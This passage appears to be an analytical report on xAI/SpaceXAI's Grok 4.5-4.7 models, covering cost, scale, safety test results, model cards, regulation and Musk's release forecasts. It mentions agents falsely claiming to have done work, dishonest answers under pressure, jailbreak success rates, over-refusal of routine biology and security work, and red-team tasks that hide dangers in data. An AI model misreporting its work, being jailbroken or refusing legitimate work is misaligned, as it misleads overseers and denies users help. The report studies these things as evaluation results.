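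At its highest effort, Grok 4.7 produced about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6, according to Digital Matters, which cites Artificial Analysis. Its cost per task also doubled, from $1.86 to $3.74, but that compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort. With both at high effort, Grok 4.7 costs about 47% more, which gives the table's estimate of $2.73. Raising the effort to xhigh adds another 37%.

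Output tokens can explain only part of the extra cost, although Digital Matters attributes it to them. If output and the total bill both doubled, spending on input must have roughly doubled too, probably because Grok 4.7 takes more steps, sends longer records, or both. Input makes up most of the bill in this kind of testing. On the current Index, Grok 4.6 writes 58,000 output tokens per task, which cost about 35 cents out of a total of $4.68. Artificial Analysis's statement in August that the output price "dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads" can be true of a hard mathematics question answered in one call, but it does not describe Grok's costs on the Index, which is made up largely of agentic tasks.

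Franzen argues that engineering teams should look at the cost per successful task. If Grok 4.7 costs twice as much as Grok 4.6 on every test, as it does on the Index, each solved task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would cost 7% more, because Grok 4.7 solves almost twice as many. But each completed task on Harvey LAB, the legal test, would cost about 62% more.

### How much of Grok 4.7's gain came from size

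The published results don't isolate the effect of model size from other changes. Musk says the larger base model was also trained on better data with a corrected recipe. The RL run was longer and harder, and most of Grok 4.7's launch results used a higher effort setting than Grok 4.6's. Even at equal effort, Grok 4.7 spends more on each task.

Grok 4.6 had already scored five points higher on the Index than Grok 4.5 without being larger, so further training alone can produce similar gains. Factual knowledge, which usually improves with size, did not rise from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7, although more cautious answering may have hidden an improvement.

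Size and RL can also reinforce each other. A model learns nothing from RL on a task if every attempt fails, because there is no success to reward. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task, eight attempts will include at least one success about 8% of the time. If a better base model raises that chance to 3%, the figure rises to 22%, and the model can learn far more from the same RL run. Some of the apparent gain from RL may therefore depend on the larger base model.

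To measure the effect of size, SpaceXAI would have to train a 1.5-trillion-parameter model and a 2.1-trillion-parameter model on the same text, then put both through the same later training. That would be very expensive. A cheaper partial check would be to publish the loss of the two existing base models on the same unseen text. This would remove the effects of RL and reasoning effort, but it wouldn't separate the effect of size from that of better data. The Grok 4.7 launch post does not report these losses.

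## Safety tests and published safety documents for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

SpaceXAI published model cards with safety results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The Grok 4.5 card came out six days after the model, and the Grok 4.6 card is dated the day of that model's release. Grok 4.7 has a new base model and new safeguards. Its launch post includes two paragraphs on safety but doesn't link to a model card, and none was found elsewhere, though one may exist.

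### Which models have a card

In June 2026, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page included a promise of "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". However, xAI had released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

| Model | Released | Model card | Known revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | July 14 | July 20 |
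| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | August 12 | August 17 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | None found | – |

Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website*, a log of changes to the company's site, confirms that the Grok 4.5 card appeared on the safety page on the evening of July 14, US time. When Grok 4.6 came out, the news site Forkast wrote of the "continued absence of a formal model card". That was wrong about Grok 4.5, whose card had been public for four weeks. Grok 4.6 now has a card too, though the article may have appeared before that card went online.

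The cards are mostly about ability. The Grok 4.6 card has 21 pages of ability results and 11 pages on safety. SpaceXAI's launch post for that model advertised its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing". The card lists 18 safety-related tests or groups of tests, up from 15 for Grok 4.5, and the additions are mainly in biology and computer security.

The Grok 4.6 model card leaves out other tests that earlier cards included. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) included FalseClaimBench, which checks whether an agent claims to have done work it never did. Grok 4.5's reports were true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI marketed Grok 4.6 for long-running agents, where this fault matters most, but left the test out of its card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, also had sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Grok 4.6 card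 has neither, although it does report tests of honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6. It says they confirmed its own findings on hacking ability, but it doesn't name them or publish their results. Most of the partners it does name measured ability rather than safety. The only outside safety result in the card comes from Scale AI, which tested refusals of radiological and nuclear requests.

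### What the cards found

SpaceXAI measures a model's knowledge with the safeguards off, because refusals would hide it. The safeguards are on when it counts how often the model helps with requests it should refuse. Many of the knowledge questions are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon.

| Result (percent) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
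| Virology laboratory problems solved, no safeguards | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| Sensitive cybersecurity questions answered correctly | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| General harmful requests answered | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Jailbreak attempts that worked, standard set | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Jailbreak attempts that worked, StrongREJECT set | 1.5 | 3.9 |
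| Self-harm conversations handled wrongly | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67 | 1.90 |

Grok 4.6 resisted SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) better than Grok 4.5, but it did worse on StrongREJECT. It also handled self-harm conversations slightly worse and gave dishonest answers almost three times as often. All these rates are low, and the model card doesn't give the number of prompts behind them, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

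Results can also differ between products. According to the card, Grok 4.6 has extra filters for the most serious harms only on "some deployment surfaces", so a business that builds the model into its own software may not get the protection SpaceXAI tested.

### HackerBench

SpaceXAI designed HackerBench, which contains hacking exercises, requests that a model should refuse and ordinary security work that it should complete. SpaceXAI reports the share of harmful or dual-use requests a model complies with and the share of benign requests it refuses. The second figure is needed because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first and still be useless to people who defend computer systems.

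On version 0.2, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the risky requests and Grok 4.5 with 7.8%. The rates were 22.8% for Opus 4.8, 25% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 refused 1.1% of benign requests and the others refused none.

Grok's lead on HackerBench is less impressive than it looks, because SpaceXAI both decides which requests a model should refuse and trains Grok to refuse them. OpenAI may deliberately allow some dual-use security work that SpaceXAI would block, and HackerBench would count that as a failure.

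Grok 4.7's score of 3.3% comes from version 0.3. The launch post has no score for Grok 4.6 on that version, so the apparent halving from Grok 4.6's 6.9% could come from the model, the safeguards or the new questions. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 rarely blocks legitimate security work, but gives no rate. It offers security companies invite-only access to the model's attack capabilities for defensive research. This eases the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate work, because SpaceXAI can refuse a request from an anonymous user but allow it from a company it has checked.

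### The LatchBio benchmark

The biology result comes from a test that SpaceXAI did not design. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) describes 107 tasks written by 14 specialists for LatchBio and a second company, American Wetware. In 46 red-team tasks, the request looks like normal research, but the attached data contain a hidden danger. For example, a user might ask for help producing a protein without mentioning that it is a toxin. The other 61 are routine tasks adapted from published studies, often with alarming words in them. One such request is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.

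A filter that reacts to words will refuse routine tasks and miss disguised dangerous ones. In July, Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness, including two older Grok models, and found that nearly all refused routine tasks more often than disguised dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91). Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had examined the data.

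The benchmark score combines the share of red-team tasks refused with the share of routine tasks completed. In SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company explains that it is a harmonic mean weighted by the number of trials. If every task has the same number of trials, the formula is:

score = 107 / (46/R + 61/C)

R is the percentage of red-team tasks refused and C is the percentage of routine tasks completed. The score approaches zero if either one does, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or nothing. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% and completed 64.8%, which gives 62.3. SpaceXAI reports 62.1%, an average over several harnesses.

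Grok 4.6 was the only model to exceed 50% on both measures, but it missed about 19 of the 46 disguised dangers and failed to complete about 21 of the 61 routine tasks. It wasn't clearly the best at refusing dangers, since the strictest Opus model in the July tests refused 62% of them. However, Opus models also had the highest refusal rates on routine work, up to 74%.

LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It detected mislabeled files and pieced together viral genomes that had been split into fragments for the task. It helped with neutralizing toxins but not with redesigning them. LatchBio also found that the version in service at the time of its analysis did much better than the versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested earlier. SpaceXAI therefore appears to have improved the model after its release, and the September result doesn't apply to every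 version customers used in August.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark, 62.4%, but its 0.3-point lead over Grok 4.6 is not meaningful on a test this small. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 has "an entirely new safeguard stack" but does not say what the new stack replaced. It had described Grok 4.6's defenses as refusal training, filters on incoming requests, controls on the model's behavior and monitoring after release.

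The launch post also omits the two percentages behind Grok 4.7's score of 62.4%. The model could have reached that score by refusing 70% of the disguised dangerous requests and completing 58% of the routine tasks, or by refusing 55% and completing 69%. A biosecurity official would probably prefer the first combination, while a biologist might prefer the second.

SpaceXAI has a reasonable case against heavy refusals. It argues that a model that refuses routine biology questions makes it harder for doctors and researchers to detect outbreaks early, a risk it calls "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". The July results show that refusals do hinder legitimate research. But a researcher who is wrongly refused loses time or switches to another model, while answering one harmful request could in the worst case contribute to many deaths. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer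 assistant open to anyone needs a different standard from a service for verified scientists, but they don't prescribe a correct balance.

### SpaceXAI's risk framework

xAI (2025) sets out its policy on catastrophic risks in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, last updated on December 30, 2025. The August 2025 version contained two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie.

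Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would meet both limits on the published figures. Even Grok 4.6's 3.9% on StrongREJECT is below the 5% limit. Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate of 1.9% isn't directly comparable with the old limit, because SpaceXAI now excludes answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The limits were also loose. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

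SpaceXAI compares both models with the framework only in general terms. It describes Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge as "sub-threshold" and says Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's thresholds and would therefore give limited help to someone already trained. The cards don't list the thresholds next to the scores, so readers can't see how close the models came. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, compared with an average of about 22% for expert virologists when the test was introduced in 2025. The Grok 4.7 launch post doesn't mention the framework.

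Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) that, according to company documents, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 violated the safety policy it had just published.

### Duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be a model card, must summarize the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. xAI states in its framework that the document complies with the law.

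SpaceXAI appears to have met the deadline for Grok 4.6, if the model's card went online on the date it carries. It published Grok 4.5's card six days late, unless it had already published the required information elsewhere. Compliance is more doubtful for Grok 4.7, because its launch post contains a few test results but no summary of a catastrophic-risk assessment. Grok 4.7 has a new base model, which makes it hard to describe as a minor update.

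The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, under which a company gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before selling it in the EU. That report doesn't have to be public, so the lack of a public model card for Grok 4.7 is not evidence that SpaceXAI broke EU rules.

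These duties may explain why Grok 4.5 was not available in the EU at launch. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8, gives July 14 as the date the model entered the EU market, so the company had apparently planned the delay. The model card is also dated July 14. SpaceXAI may have held the model back in Europe while it finished its paperwork, but this is only an inference from the dates.

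### Outside findings on safeguards

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranked Grok 4.5's safeguards the weakest among four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test.

This is nearly the reverse of the HackerBench result, where Sol let through far more risky requests than Grok. HackerBench mostly shows what a company allows in ordinary use, while FAR.AI tested whether a determined user could get past those limits, which matters more for the worst kinds of misuse.

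SpaceXAI had described Grok 4.5 as robust because only 0.73% of jailbreak attempts worked. That average can hide a serious weakness. If 7 techniques out of 1,000 work every time and the rest never do, the average is 0.7%, but an attacker needs only one of the seven. On the same kind of test, Grok 4.6's rate was 0.04%, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether SpaceXAI fixed what FAR.AI found.

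In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the chatbot's overall risk "Unacceptable". The review is weak evidence about the safeguards in Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 because it predates all three and covered the consumer apps' age checks and content moderation as well as the model.

### Testing with five weeks between releases

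The three releases came five to six weeks apart, and SpaceXAI's published documents show signs of haste. SpaceXAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card within five days, including its results on HackerBench, self-harm and honesty. The first Grok 4.5 card described some tests of dangerous knowledge as run with safeguards on. The July 20 revision of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives the same scores but describes the tests as run with safeguards off. It also lists 38.4% for Grok 4.5 on a search test where the first version had 85.3%, apparently because someone copied the numbers from a different test.

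Outside evaluators have even less time. FAR.AI published its ranking two weeks before Grok 4.6 replaced the model it had tested. LatchBio published its analysis of Grok 4.6 on September 1, twenty days after Grok 4.6 was released and twenty days before Grok 4.7 was.

Fast releases can improve safety because they let SpaceXAI fix a weakness within weeks. A five-week schedule is easier to justify for Grok 4.6, which extended Grok 4.5 and could reuse much of its testing. Grok 4.7 combined a new base model with new safeguards, so earlier test results are a poor guide to its behavior. It therefore needed more new testing than Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI published less about it.

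## How Musk's forecasts for Grok turned out

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 in the order Musk gave on July 28, but nearly every date he gave for them was too early. His forecast that Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models was wrong, and he had scaled it back a week before the release.

| Date made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2025 | Grok 5, with 6 trillion parameters, in early 2026 | Still not out on December 7, 2026 |
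| April 2026 | Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion, in early May | No sign of a release |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, three weeks after that | July 8, about six weeks late |
| May 25 | V9-Medium in two to three weeks | Came as Grok 4.5, after 44 days |
| June 28 | A 2-trillion model in August | Came as Grok 4.7 on September 21 |
| June 28 | A model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year | July and September only, so far |
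| July 17 | The 2-trillion model might exceed Kimi K3 | Correct on the agentic tests with scores for both |
| July 24 | Grok 4.6 in two weeks, Grok 4.7 in four | After 19 days and 59 days |
| July 28 | Grok 4.6 around August 7 | August 12 |
| July 28 | Grok 4.7 more token-efficient than Grok 4.6 | Wrong: it uses more tokens per task |
| August 4 | Grok 4.6 the following week | Correct |
| About August 12 | Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks | After about 40 days |
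| August 15 | Grok 4.7 has a "good chance" of exceeding all current models | It did not |
| September 2 | Grok 4.7 in ten days | After 19 days |
| September 14 | Grok 4.7 roughly level with Claude Opus 5 | Behind it in software, ahead in legal work |

### Release dates

Most of these releases took between one and a half and three times as long as Musk said. Doubling his waits would have given good estimates for Grok 4.7. His forecast of July 24 becomes September 18 and his forecast of September 2 becomes September 22, and the model came out between September 18 and 22. Four of the forecasts concern the same release, which weakens the evidence for a pattern. As one date for Grok 4.7 approached, Musk replaced it with another a few weeks away.

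This may be partly because the end of a base model's training is easier to predict than the end of RL. Engineers decide in advance how much text a base model will learn from, and they can measure how much of it the chips process in a day, so they can calculate roughly when the run will end. RL has no fixed end, because the team can continue as long as scores improve and may find faults that send it back to an earlier stage. If the larger base model was finished around July 24, as Musk expected, the remaining work took about 59 days, two weeks more than Grok 4.5 had needed. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7's RL run was longer than Grok 4.6's, which is consistent with the remaining work taking longer.

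Musk's forecast of monthly models was much less accurate. Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports his plan for a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month until the end of the year. Grok 4.5 met that description in July, and Grok 4.7 did in September. Grok 4.6 did not, because it extended Grok 4.5. No new main Grok model reached the public in October or November.

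### The roadmaps of November 2025 and April 2026

Musk's earlier roadmaps were less accurate than his July announcement. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025). He expected it in early 2026. The same article describes Grok 5 as twice the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies that each has 3 trillion parameters. By Musk's figures, the "larger" Grok 4.7 is therefore smaller than Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

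In April 2026 Musk set out a series of smaller steps instead. BestHub's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* lists Grok 4.3 with 0.5 trillion parameters, Grok 4.4 with 1 trillion in early May, and Grok 4.5 with 1.5 trillion three weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) confirms the April launch of Grok 4.3, but xAI skipped Grok 4.4, and the next model in the series was Grok 4.5. Prokerala reported that the 0.5-trillion-parameter model was still answering users on X in late June, so xAI had apparently not deployed a 1-trillion-parameter model under another name either.

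Grok 4.4, which was not released, is an important exception to the idea that Musk's forecasts are reliable for models already in training. When he said it was only a few weeks away, xAI was training seven models, the smallest with 1 trillion parameters, according to BestHub. Grok 4.4 was probably one of them. xAI may have dropped it because Grok 4.5 was nearly ready and would have replaced it within a month, but Musk's later posts on V9-Medium, as reported, include no explanation.

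### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, the day before Musk said his 2-trillion-parameter model might beat it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. It is almost twice the size of Grok 4.6 and a third larger than Grok 4.7. It is also an open-weight model, so others can download the parameters and run it on their own machines. Moonshot promised to release the parameters on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and they are now available under a licence that puts some limits on commercial use.

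K3's results at launch explain why Musk was cautious. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points above Grok 4.5, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects. Axios reported that developers in blind comparisons run by the testing company Arena preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. K3 was less reliable on facts. It answered 46% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

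Grok 4.6 overtook K3 on the Index in August without the extra parameters. Artificial Analysis described its score of 61 as "just ahead of Kimi K3". K3 probably scored 59 or 60 by then, because its rivals' scores had risen about two points since mid-July.

A lead of one or two points means little on this index. The August 6 revision alone raised Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points, according to Artificial Analysis. The individual tests are more informative. The table shows Artificial Analysis's current scores for K3 at max effort and Grok 4.6 at xhigh, and the few comparable figures from SpaceXAI's launch post for Grok 4.7.

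| Test | Kimi K3 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase 1.1, long office projects (Elo) | 1496 | 1538 | 1657 |
| GDPval, office assignments (Elo) | 1543 | 1661 | 1695 |
| AutomationBench-AA, business software (%) | 58.3 | 67.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line jobs (%) | 12.6 | 17.2 | 38.0 |
| SciCode, scientific programming (%) | 59.5 | 53.0 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions (%) | 46.9 | 44.1 | – |
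| CritPt, research physics (%) | 23.4 | 19.7 | – |
| GDP.pdf, professional documents (%) | 22.0 | 17.2 | – |
| AA-LCR 1.1, long documents (%) | 88.7 | 81.0 | – |

Grok 4.6 leads on all four agentic tests and K3 on the other five, so the Index can put either model ahead, depending on how it weights them. Under version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced in September, Grok 4.6's four leads are worth about 1.8 points and K3's five about 2.2, if GDPval ratings convert to points the same way as AA-Briefcase ratings. Grok 4.6's lower hallucination rate roughly cancels the difference. Kryukov and Petrov's Ruby on Rails test favoured K3. Overall, the two models look about equal.

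Musk's forecast was about the larger model, Grok 4.7, which did better. It solved three times as many Terminal-Bench tasks as K3, and its AA-Briefcase rating implies that it would beat K3 in about 72% of direct comparisons. SpaceXAI published no Grok 4.7 scores on the five tests where K3 beat Grok 4.6, so Grok 4.7 may still trail K3 in science or document work. By October, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench.

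### The forecast that Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models

Musk made his boldest claim as Grok 4.6 came out, predicting that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on SpaceX data. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports this prediction, along with his promise of "something special." The Standard reported that he made a similar claim in reply to Cognition's praise of Grok 4.6. He added that Anthropic might soon release better models, but said he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 at real-world engineering.

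Musk was more careful in two posts on August 15. Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7* (2026) records one in which he called Fable 5 "smarter overall" and recommended Grok 4.6 as "much faster and lower cost". In the other, he gave Grok 4.7 "a good chance of exceeding all current models in intelligence". Because he didn't claim certainty, a single failure does not prove that he misjudged the odds.

The fair comparison is with the models on sale at the time, chiefly Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these, only Sol appears in the main table of SpaceXAI's launch post, where it beat Grok 4.7 on two of the seven tests. Grok 4.7's narrow lead over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is doubtful, because Artificial Analysis measured Sol at 39.9%, higher than both the score SpaceXAI lists for Sol and Grok 4.7's 38%.

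Opus 5, the highest-ranked of the August models, did better still. Artificial Analysis measured it at 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and SpaceXAI's own August model card lists it at 74% on DeepSWE, three points above Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 clearly leads all three August rivals on Harvey LAB, the legal test, but it would have needed many more results like that for the claim to be true.

Under the weights in version 4.3 of the Index, the listed scores give Grok 4.6 an overall score of roughly 44 points, and Grok 4.7's published improvements raise that to about 47. On the same version, Sol has 47, Fable 5 has 50 and Opus 5 has 51. To match Opus 5, Grok 4.7 would have to beat Grok 4.6 by an average of about eight points on the six tests for which SpaceXAI gave no new score. Gains of that size are possible, but SpaceXAI would have had good reason to advertise them.

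The competition was also stronger by September 21. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 points on version 4.3. These models count against the claim about engineering, because Musk made it with Anthropic's next models in mind, but they should not count against a forecast about "current" models in August. Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench, and Astra beat Grok 4.7 on EEBench.

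Musk had already lowered expectations by then. On September 14 he put Grok 4.7 at about the level of Opus 5.0, "not 5.1", and said the team still had to fix its performance with images and other media, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). He now thought Grok 4.9 might be the version to match Astra or Fable. The comparison with Opus 5.0 slightly overstated Grok 4.7's ability on long software tasks, but it was far closer to the results than his forecast a month earlier.

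It is unclear whether Grok 4.7 received the SpaceX data that Musk had partly based his August claim on. The launch post does not mention any SpaceX data.

### Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 in December 2026

Grok 4.7 was still SpaceXAI's newest generally available text model in early December. Musk says its successor, Grok 4.8, has 2.5 trillion parameters, about 19% more than Grok 4.7. In mid-September he said Grok 4.8 would finish training that week. He probably meant the base model, because on November 10 he said Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

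Musk said a software rewrite was one reason development took so long. SpaceXAI replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used programs for training and running models, with its own code in C and C++. The team also revised much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Musk said the model's test scores were rising but that he was not impressed with its current state.

Limited access for Grok Bot users was to begin that week, followed by one or two more weeks of refinement. No general release came in that period. At the end of November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) still found no price, benchmark result or release date. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) describes a rumour of a December 9 launch, based on one person's reading of a faint "9" in a teaser image. SpaceXAI had not confirmed the rumour.

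Grok 5 is at least eight months late. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported on December 7 that it was still unreleased and that SpaceXAI had not announced its final size. In April, Musk said that models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters were both in training, but not which would become Grok 5. In August, he said SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data the company had produced in 25 years. According to the same article, SpaceX's deal to rent computing power to Anthropic, whose models Grok 5 is supposed to beat, involves about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

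Musk's original forecast implied a wait of about four and a half months, from mid-November 2025 to the end of March 2026. Even twice that wait, which would have put the release in mid-August, was too short. Engineers have much less experience to base a date on for a model that is several times larger than any recent Grok and trained partly on new data than for another round of reinforcement learning on a finished base model.

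Musk's claims about what Grok 5 can do have become stronger over the same period. In November 2025 he gave it a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In April, according to BestHub, he wrote that "Grok 5 is AGI". When he was asked in September how close Grok 4.8 would come to AGI, he answered that AGI would be Grok 5.

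### Honest optimism or promotion

Musk has an obvious reason to promote Grok. SpaceX is a listed company that has spent heavily on AI, and promising a model that will beat all others may persuade customers to wait for it instead of signing with a rival. The pattern of his claims fits this explanation. In August he said Grok 4.7 would lead the field. In September he said Grok 4.9 might match the leaders and Grok 5 might surpass them.

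But he also often concedes that a rival is better, which promotion alone does not explain. He praised Fable 5 in August, and in November, when someone asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, he answered "Not as good." Both remarks could have driven customers away from SpaceXAI. His June estimate that Grok 4.5 was "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus" was also reasonably accurate, since the model came within two points of Opus 4.8 on the Index ten days later.

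Musk's accuracy seems to depend mostly on whether his staff can already test the model. They could when he made his statements about Grok 4.5 in June, Grok 4.7 in mid-September and Grok 4.8 in November, and the two statements that outsiders can check were roughly accurate. He made the August claims about Grok 4.7 more than a month before its release, when much of its RL was probably unfinished. Sincere optimism and salesmanship would both tend to make him overrate a model at that stage, so it is impossible to tell from his record which one explains the claims.

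In late July, a reader could rely on Musk's forecasts for the existence and order of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, and probably for their sizes, and could treat his dates as the earliest plausible ones. Even the more reliable parts of his forecasts can be wrong, as the lost Grok 4.4 shows.

Musk's next forecast, on November 10, was that Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months, or between early January and early February 2027. It is too early to check that forecast. If this wait also turns out to be twice as long as he said, Grok 5 will arrive between March and May, and Anthropic may have replaced Opus 5.5 by then.
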